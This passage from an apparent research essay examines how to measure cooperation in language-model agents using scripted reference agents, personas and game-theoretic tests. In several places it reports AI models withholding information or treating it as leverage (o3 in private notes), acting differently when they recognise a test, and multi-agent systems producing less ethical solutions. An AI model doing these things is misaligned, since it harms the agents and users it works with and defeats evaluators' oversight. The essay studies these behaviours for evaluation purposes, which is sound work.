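*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness, competitiveness and altruism, which is not one of the four tendencies above. It uses 8,376 questions, each of which separates two neighbouring levels of a tendency. For example, an agent at −2 should answer correctly and one at −3 should not.

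At level 0 for cooperativeness, the middle of the scale, an agent works with others when this helps to achieve its stated goal and declines when it doesn't. If the goal is its own payoff, that agent is a payoff maximiser, so the middle of these scales is not halfway between selfish and altruistic. An agent at −3 refuses to cooperate even when this destroys its own project. Using −3 as the selfish reference would mean comparing the learned agent with one that harms itself to avoid cooperating. An over-cooperative agent might take on 90 of 100 files to help its partner, although the best split is 50 each and the extra load could crash the system.

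GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the question's band without seeing the intended one. Its answer matched the intended band exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. Even a judge that always answered "−2 to +2" would reach 67 per cent on the second measure, because the battery uses six bands equally often and that answer is within one level at both ends for four of them. Agreement was much better for cooperativeness, at 62.1 per cent exact and 97.1 per cent within one level.

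Romero and colleagues note that there is no independent standard for the correct bands, because language models used the same descriptions to both write and judge the questions. They have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's level, so its altruism scale is untested as a way to check a model prompted to act altruistically.

### Role-players and Schelling diagrams

Prompted agents can also show what kind of conflict an environment creates. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. In the public goods game with four players, 20 units each and a return of 0.4 units per unit paid in, the two lines are:

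| Number of others who pay in everything | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays in everything | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Agent keeps everything | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

Comparing the two values in a column shows what a selfish agent would do. Keeping everything earns 12 units more in every column. This advantage is called greed at the right-hand end, where everyone else cooperates, and fear at the left-hand end, where nobody else does. Whether the group has a dilemma depends on a diagonal comparison between everyone paying in, which earns each of the four 32 units, and nobody paying in, which earns each 20. In the payoffs given earlier, the Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

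In larger environments, nobody can calculate these lines from the rules. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimated them by having role-players running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna play two five-agent games. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while someone cleans a shared river, and agents score only for the apples they eat. In OpenHarvest, a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Both games also have hidden rules that the agents must discover, such as which combinations of tools remove which waste.

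The prompts for the two roles differed in only one item. The cooperator was told that it cared more about the group's total than its own score, and the defector that it cared only about its own score. The defector was free to clean. Guo and colleagues tested every number of cooperators from zero to five, using three versions of each game and five trials of up to 400 steps per version.

In OpenHarvest, players earned more by defecting than by cooperating, however many of the others cooperated, so they had both greed and fear as motives to defect. In OpenCleanup, as in Chicken, greed was the only motive. A lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector in a group with no cooperators, because there are no apples unless someone cleans.

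The diagrams show what the two roles earned, but not how much each cleaned or how many apples each left to regrow. A self-interested agent has good reason to clean if nobody else does, so some "defectors" may have cleaned. The "cooperators" may also have been better or worse at discovering the tools. In either case, the distance between the lines partly measures something other than cooperation. With three versions per group, chance could also have affected that distance considerably.

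The diagrams also raise a question about another result in the paper. Guo and colleagues had five different models play together, without roles. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow because the others ate them. The paper describes Claude as a cooperator that sacrificed its own reward for the public good in one game and gave up in the other. But a payoff maximiser might have done much the same, since cleaning can increase a player's own payoff when others won't do it, and restraint in OpenHarvest never does. To test this, an experimenter could replace Claude with the same model prompted to play a selfish role. If it cleaned as much as Claude did, Claude's cleaning would be no evidence of concern for the group.

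### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by having language models write complete strategies before the game. The instruction was still a loose word such as "aggressive" or "cooperative", but the model turned it into a fixed strategy that the experimenters could read and test. They could therefore tell that most of ChatGPT-4o's "cooperative" strategies were close to tit-for-tat.

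A written strategy is much easier to check than a model that chooses afresh in every round. A strategy that depends only on the previous round has five cases to inspect: the first move and the replies to the four possible pairs of moves. A model that chooses afresh responds to a different history each round, and ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have more than a million possible histories. A written strategy also can't drift out of its role, and it won't change when a company updates its model.

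This works only where someone can list the possible moves, so it doesn't solve the problem of negotiation. But in a negotiation over ten coins, an experimenter could have a script with a known altruism weight decide which divisions to offer and accept, and have a language model put those decisions into words. The experimenter would then know exactly how generous the reference agent is, and only its persuasiveness would depend on the model.

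### Placebo personas

A role prompt may change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the role's content. It makes the prompt longer and casts the model as a character, which may be enough to alter its choices. Suppose a model gives away 30 of 100 points without a role, 45 when told to be kind, and 42 when told that it loves jazz. The jazz lover is a placebo, a persona that resembles the one being tested but has no bearing on the payoffs. Only 3 of the 15 extra points can therefore be attributed to kindness.

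Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, made a related comparison to predict how people play games. In one game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. GPT-4o without a persona asked for 19 in 87 per cent of trials, while people mostly asked for 17 or 18. Manning and Horton then tried four sets of personas and weighted the characters in each set to match the human choices as closely as possible. One set described how many steps ahead a player thinks. The others were historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types and characters told always to pick a particular number.

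They measured the distance between the model's choices and people's with a statistic that is 0 for a perfect match. The model scored 2.7 without a persona and 0.3 with the personas based on steps of reasoning. The irrelevant personas made little difference (2.16 for the historical figures and 2.36 for the personality types), so the drop to 0.3 is hard to attribute to the mere presence of a persona.

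The characters with fixed numbers matched the human choices perfectly. But when Manning and Horton applied the same mixtures to two variants of the game with different payoff rules, these characters, the historical figures and the personality types all did worse than the model without a persona. The reasoning personas remained much closer to people's choices in both variants. In a later experiment with 1,500 newly generated games, they assigned the choices people made an average of 1.54 times as much probability as the model without a persona did.

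A prompted reference agent can fail in the same way as the fixed-number characters. A model told to give away 50 of its 100 points matches a payoff equaliser in the ordinary dictator game. If the recipient instead gets 2 points for each point given, the model still gives 50, but an equaliser would give less. The instruction should therefore describe the objective, and the experimenter should test the model in games that the instruction doesn't mention.

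### Checks before use

The first test for a prompted reference agent is a set of small games in which the correct choice for its assigned disposition is known. A pure altruist must cooperate with a constant defector and give everything away even if the recipient gets only half of it. A payoff maximiser that knows its partner's rule must exploit an unconditional cooperator but cooperate with tit-for-tat until the last round. It must also choose 5 points for each player over 4 for itself and 1 for the other. If it chooses the second option, it is playing a competitor. If a prompted model makes the correct choice in all of 60 independent trials, its error rate is probably below 5 per cent.

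Trials that prompt a language model to play a role should use several wordings of that role. Suppose the selfish role gives away 10 points, and the altruistic role gives away 90 with one wording and 40 with another. On a normalised scale from 0 (the selfish role) to 1 (the altruistic role), a learned agent that gives away 30 would score 0.25 with the first wording and 0.67 with the second. The experimenter should also run a placebo persona and a version without a role, and use graded instructions to check whether mild, strong and absolute versions of a role have increasingly strong effects.

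Small games can't show whether a model will keep playing its role over time. In OpenSocialJax, an agent may make 2,000 decisions in one episode, and it keeps notes that can lead it to depart from its instructions. In OpenHarvest, Claude's agents, which had no assigned role, were more restrained than other models, but from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile. A model playing an altruist might reach the same conclusion, so the experimenter should compare its behaviour at the start and end of an episode.

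The role-player also has to pass a test in the environment where it will serve as a reference. The experimenter should count actions that follow from the role, such as cleaning the river, instead of relying on the role-player's score or explanations. Like other language models, the role-player may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Finally, the experimenter should record the exact model version, the settings and the full prompt. Phelps and Russell found differences between the three versions of GPT-3.5 they used, so the same prompt can produce a different reference agent after an update. Tit-for-tat will play the same way in ten years, but a prompted reference agent may be impossible to run again once its model is withdrawn. Experimenters can preserve its scores by saving a complete record of its play, but they can't use that record to test the agent with new partners.

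## Objections to inferring a disposition from a matching score

Suppose a language model scores the same as a pure altruist in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and an evaluator concludes that it will be generous to other agents when a company deploys it. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The score reflects what the model tends to do, not what it is able to do.
- Agents with the same score have the same disposition.
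- The behaviour is stable, so the model would have scored about the same if the experimenter had described the game differently.
- The behaviour carries over from the game to deployment.

An evaluator who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

### Inability that looks like restraint

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns against mistaking strategic incompetence for safety because it believes current language-model agents are not very strategic or goal-oriented. If so, cooperation or defection in a toy game may not reflect any intention, and a more capable version of a cooperative model might exploit its partners. Harder games don't solve the problem, because a good result in a complex scenario may reflect general reasoning ability.

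Competence checks answer part of this objection. The control from an earlier section, in which a model picks its own payoff with no other player, tests whether it can identify the larger number. An experimenter could extend this control to a whole game by replacing an unconditional cooperator with a machine whose two buttons always give 3 and 5 points. A model that presses the 5-point button for 20 rounds scores 100. If the same model scores only 60 with a partner it knows will always cooperate, it gave up 40 points that it was able to get. If it also scores 60 with the machine, its score with the partner is not evidence of restraint.

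Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated ability from willingness in a larger environment. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require several pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Requesting and sending pieces carries no penalty, and each copy is instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue. Scripted agents that request everything they need, send everything they are asked for and submit each task as soon as it is ready complete 204 tasks on average, which is used as the maximum achievable score.

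The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the models only had to share. When the system answered all the requests, the models only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. These are some of the results, as percentages of the ceiling:

| Model | Full game | Only sharing tested | Only asking and submitting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
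| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had fairly similar scores in the full game for opposite reasons. Gemini shared readily but was bad at asking and submitting, while GPT-5-mini asked and submitted well but shared little.

The o3-mini result shows that the method doesn't isolate willingness perfectly. If the model's willingness to share had been fixed, automating its requests could only have helped, but its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ceiling. In the full game, it had answered about 95 per cent of requests truthfully. Either coping with many requests at once is a separate skill, or the automated requests changed how the model treated the other agents.

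The case against o3 is stronger because it doesn't depend on a single condition. o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of the private notes it wrote before acting. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so.

Yadav and colleagues say some of this withholding suggests competitive aims, but indifference could explain it more simply. A reference agent that maximises its own payoff is indifferent between sending and withholding here, because neither affects its revenue. A group of such agents could therefore score anywhere from almost nothing to the ceiling, depending on how they break ties.

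When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared, o3's output almost tripled. A competitor that subtracts the recipient's gain from its own would have kept withholding pieces, because each of the four pieces in a $10,000 task is worth about $2,500 to the recipient. o3's response to the bonus fits an agent that counts mainly its own payoff. It also fits an agent that had misunderstood what the experimenters wanted, since an explicit instruction to request, share and submit raised o3's output by 83 per cent without changing payoffs.

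### Different rules behind one score

Earlier examples showed that a constant cooperator and a late defector can earn the same 30 points, and that an agent with an altruism weight of 0.3 can cooperate as often as a coin-tosser. A group average is even less informative about individual agents. If ten agents cooperate in 40 per cent of rounds on average, each may cooperate 40 per cent of the time, or four may always cooperate while six never do.

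*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found such a mismatch by repeating, with LLM agents, an experiment that had placed people on two networks of about 600 players each. Players had four neighbours on average in one network, a grid, and between 2 and 16 in the other. They earned 7 units from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. A player facing a defector therefore earns nothing either way, so even a payoff maximiser is indifferent when all its neighbours defect. The researchers tested nine open-weight models on the grid and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to people's.

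Because they chose the model for its average, the similar averages are weak evidence that it behaves like people. The spread of individual cooperation rates is more informative. In this table, each average is followed by the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
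| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

People differed from one another much more than the Llama 4 agents did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated random players that all cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average. They measured how far, on average, individual cooperation rates would have to move to turn one population's distribution into the other's. The random players were closer to people than Llama 4 was on the grid with new neighbours each round (12.5 percentage points against 13.6) and on the uneven network with fixed neighbours (7.4 against 9.1). Llama 4 was closer on the uneven network with new neighbours (10.9 against 12.6). Using the human average gave the random players an advantage, but they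 responded to nothing in the game and still resembled people about as well as Llama 4 did.

The researchers then replaced 20 per cent of the Llama 4 agents with agents that tossed a fair coin in every round. On the grid with new neighbours, this reduced the distance from 13.6 to 9.5 points. Arithmetic may account for much of the improvement. If 80 per cent of a population cooperates in 23.8 per cent of rounds and the rest in 50 per cent, the average is 29.0 per cent, almost exactly the human figure. The mixture also increases the spread. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, adding coin-tossers made the match slightly worse.

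Adding noise didn't reproduce the way people decide either. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the simulated players with people on how the chance of cooperating depended on a player's own last move and its neighbours' last moves. On the fixed grid, the typical error for players that had just cooperated was about 40 percentage points with Llama 4 alone and 26 with coin-tossers added. In both cases, players that had just defected responded to more cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction to people.

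Comparing response profiles thus revealed a difference that the averages had hidden. Such comparisons are the best available reply to the objection that many rules produce the same score, but they cover only the situations that the experimenter samples. For example, an agent that plays tit-for-tat for 20 rounds and always defects afterward has the same profile as tit-for-tat in any test of 20 rounds or fewer.

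### Wording and option order

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in several classic games, changing one detail of the prompt at a time. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the same wording and payoffs, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. A program that always takes the first option would shift by 100 points, and Qwen's shift was more than half of that.

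These are extreme cases. When Bin Tareaf gave the models the same information in a different form, their behaviour changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. When he changed the content, for instance by giving a model a self-interested persona or describing one action as exploiting the other player, their behaviour changed significantly in 56 of 111. Responding to content is often reasonable, since an agent told that it is selfish ought to behave differently. The rate for changes of form may be an underestimate, because most of the altered prompts were run only ten times, so the test could miss moderate shifts.

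When an experimenter randomises the order of the options, as Affonso did, an average of 50 per cent doesn't show whether a model is undecided or simply picks the first option. Experimenters should therefore report the score for each version of the prompt as well as the average.

Suppose two models each cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds over ten wordings, with 40 independent rounds for each wording. The first model's rate stays between 50 and 70 per cent on every wording, which is within the range expected of an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability of 60 per cent. The second always cooperates on six of the wordings and never on the other four. Only the first has a stable tendency to cooperate about 60 per cent of the time.

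### Familiar games and recognised tests

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, so the models may repeat a known result instead of responding to the payoffs. To test this, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, rejecting an offer normally leaves both players with nothing. In the altered version, the player who rejects gets 40 points, so a payoff maximiser rejects every offer below 40.

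Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning-trained model called R1-Distill, did this. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it more points. Its threshold was close to one third of the total, the level below which people are conventionally said to reject offers. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. In an altered Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating always earned more, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as if following the usual advice to defect in the last round.

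A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites several studies in which this happened, and considers the risk especially great in simulations that look very different from a model's normal work. A model that cooperates because it has recognised a test of cooperation could match a cooperative reference agent with every partner and in every round.

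Relabelling the moves only partly prevents a model from recognising a game. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves GREEN and BROWN, which removed the familiar words but left payoffs that a model could still recognise. Asking the model whether it recognises the experiment isn't enough either, because Bin Tareaf found that whether models could name an experiment did not predict how they behaved in it.

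An experimenter can build a game's payoffs into an ordinary-looking task, such as sharing files between two users' projects, and compare how a model behaves in each. If the model cooperates only in the game, its score there is a poor guide to its disposition. A model that cooperates in both may still have recognised both as tests.

### Changes between versions

Cooperation rates also vary greatly between models, and between versions of the same product. In Affonso's experiment, all 25 models scored fairly similarly in coordination games, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3.

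The paper reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation for OpenAI's models, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The paper then warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. By the paper's figures, that move raises the defection rate from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, which is slightly less than double. This is still a large change for a company that expected the new version to behave like the old one.

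OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 per cent of rounds, so the decline doesn't apply to all the company's newer models. However, GPT-5.4 faced only scripted partners, while the Mini models also played one another. An evaluator has to repeat the measurement for each new version because of these differences, though they don't show that any single version is unstable. Affonso had planned tests with cover stories and assigned personalities but did not run them at scale, so the published rates describe the models' behaviour in plainly worded games.

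### From games to team tasks

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that behaviour in games carries over to other work. Kumar et al. measured how 41 open-weight models played six games, then had the same models analyse scientific data in teams. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, drew on a shared budget and produced a report. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

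Kumar and colleagues estimated how each game measure was related to these scores, after allowing for model size and results on standard ability tests. These are the estimated differences for a model that is one standard deviation higher on a measure, for five of the six games:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
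| Larger withdrawals in the O-ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken when players can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All of these estimates except +0.043 differ from zero by more than their stated uncertainty.

The O-ring game is the only one in the table whose results point in the same direction for all three outcomes. Ten players are split into two groups of five. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool to do its part of a job. A group's output depends on the product of its members' contributions, so one poor contribution can ruin it. If both groups succeed, each player gets 20 points minus its own withdrawal.

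Kumar and colleagues treat smaller withdrawals as more cooperative, but reference agents show that this is true only up to a point. If everyone withdraws 10 points, each player earns 10. If everyone withdraws 6, both groups succeed and each player earns 14, but if everyone withdraws 5, both groups fail and each player loses 5. A total-payoff maximiser and a payoff maximiser will therefore both withdraw 6 if they expect the others to do so. In the weakest-link game, where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in either group, a payoff maximiser that expects maximum effort from the others also makes maximum effort. Success in these two games requires coordination but reveals little about how much weight an agent gives to others' payoffs.

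The common-pool and public goods games do distinguish selfish agents from altruistic ones, and their results are mixed. Models that gave more to the group produced reports that scored higher for quality but lower for accuracy and completeness. Models that took more from the common pool when punishment was impossible scored higher for quality, while those that took more when it was possible scored lower. The size of these opposite estimates suggests that the two measures of taking rise and fall together across models, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. A model one standard deviation higher on both would have a predicted quality score only 0.13 higher.

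The stated uncertainty is also probably too small. A model's game measures are the same in all its team runs, so the study has only 41 independent cases for these measures, although the analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. The equation for the team results includes eleven characteristics of the models but no term for other differences between them, and therefore treats repeated results from one model as separate evidence.

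Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association, and they tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters. Their study gives some support for using games to screen models quickly, since all six games together take about 1.5 minutes and a single team run takes about 10. It gives less support for expecting an agent that is generous in a game to be generous in deployment. The teams pursued a common goal, so the tasks did not test how agents behave when their users' interests conflict.

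### When the company changes

A model's behaviour can depend on the agents around it, as when Claude Opus 5.5 stopped acting with restraint in OpenHarvest. Anthropic simulated a consultancy and a software team using agents with different roles, and found that these multi-agent systems produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

Testing only one group size isn't enough. City St George's, a university in London, describes a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which groups of language models settled on choices that differed from their individual members' preferences, and the behaviour could change qualitatively as groups grew. The study used a deliberately minimal coordination task and doesn't present the mismatch as a departure from human values. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the broader claim that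 safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups.

An agent that behaves differently with new partners may still have a stable disposition, since tit-for-tat also cooperates at different rates with different partners. Response rates are therefore likely to carry over to new partners better than an overall rate of cooperation. But a model's responses to one partner at a time may not predict what happens when several agents divide up a job and none of them is responsible for the whole.

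As with the battery of scripted partners, an experimenter can test whether a model's measured response rates transfer by using them to predict its behavior in a new group. It helps to compare this prediction with one from a reference agent that ignores its partners and repeats the model's average rate. If the response rates don't predict better than this simpler agent, measuring them has added nothing.

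### Measuring one property at a time

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the properties that produce cooperation instead of judging agents by how they act in a whole dilemma. Its initial list has 27 properties in five groups, covering an agent's motives, its understanding of other agents, its communication, its response to norms and its strategic skill. Examples are altruism, the wish to be better off than others, the tendency to keep commitments and the ability to resist exploitation. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property and, separately, how that property affects groups of agents.

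This approach lets an experimenter test one property with many different tasks, so no single wording or famous game determines the result. Small tasks also make it easier to separate a tendency from an ability, and sometimes to hide that they are tests.

The measurements still need reference agents. A test of altruism is useful only if a pure altruist scores high, a payoff maximiser scores low and a random chooser doesn't pass for mildly altruistic. On the slider questionnaire, a random chooser does pass about half the time. A test of whether an agent wants to be ahead has to distinguish a competitor from a payoff maximiser. A test of exploitability needs an opponent that is good at exploiting, because a badly trained one would make every agent look robust. Failed exploiters similarly distorted the scale in Melting Pot.

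Scripted agents are even more useful for finding out how a property affects a group, because an experimenter can change one number and nothing else. In the game where each of two agents can give up 2 points to give the other 1, raising both agents' altruism weight from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers each one's payoff from 0 to −1. Prompting a language model to be more altruistic might also make it more talkative or more trusting, and the experimenter couldn't tell which change had affected the group.

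Separate measurements may not predict what an agent does when its properties act together. For example, an agent that keeps its promises but is bad at judging whom to trust may be easy to exploit. The Foundation acknowledges that many of the properties it lists overlap and that the results could be sensitive to how researchers define them. It therefore keeps whole scenarios to check whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome.

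### Human behaviour as the standard

Bin Tareaf compared twelve language models with published results from experiments on people. Average cooperation in human studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma ranges from 20 to 50 per cent, but two of the models cooperated in fewer than 10 per cent of rounds and the other ten in more than 70 per cent.

A simple learning program did reach the human range, cooperating 42 per cent of the time. The program, a Roth–Erev learner, becomes more likely to repeat actions that have earned it points and gives no weight to anyone else's payoff. It probably cooperated that often because it starts by choosing more or less at random and learns little in ten rounds. A program that cooperated at random 35 per cent of the time would also be in the range, so matching the human rate is no evidence of humanlike motives.

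The public goods game raises the same difficulty. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed about half of what they had, as people do. A program that chooses uniformly at random also contributes half on average, and so does one that always picks the midpoint. By the tenth round, people's contributions typically fall to about 15 per cent, and no model came close to that. Seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the start.

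The contributions of a scripted conditional cooperator, which bases what it gives on what the others give, fell from 48 per cent to 7 per cent. This shows that a simple rule can produce the human pattern of decline, and that the game is long enough for the decline to appear. Without this reference agent, the experimenter couldn't have ruled out that something in the set-up kept everyone's contributions high.

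Human data are the right standard when researchers want language models to stand in for people, but the available data are narrow. Most of Bin Tareaf's data came from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and three of his seven standards are each based on one experiment. A human score is less helpful for judging whether an agent will exploit others, because some people exploit others too. An evaluation that uses a human range should therefore also report the scores of a payoff maximiser, a random chooser and a simple learner in the same game.
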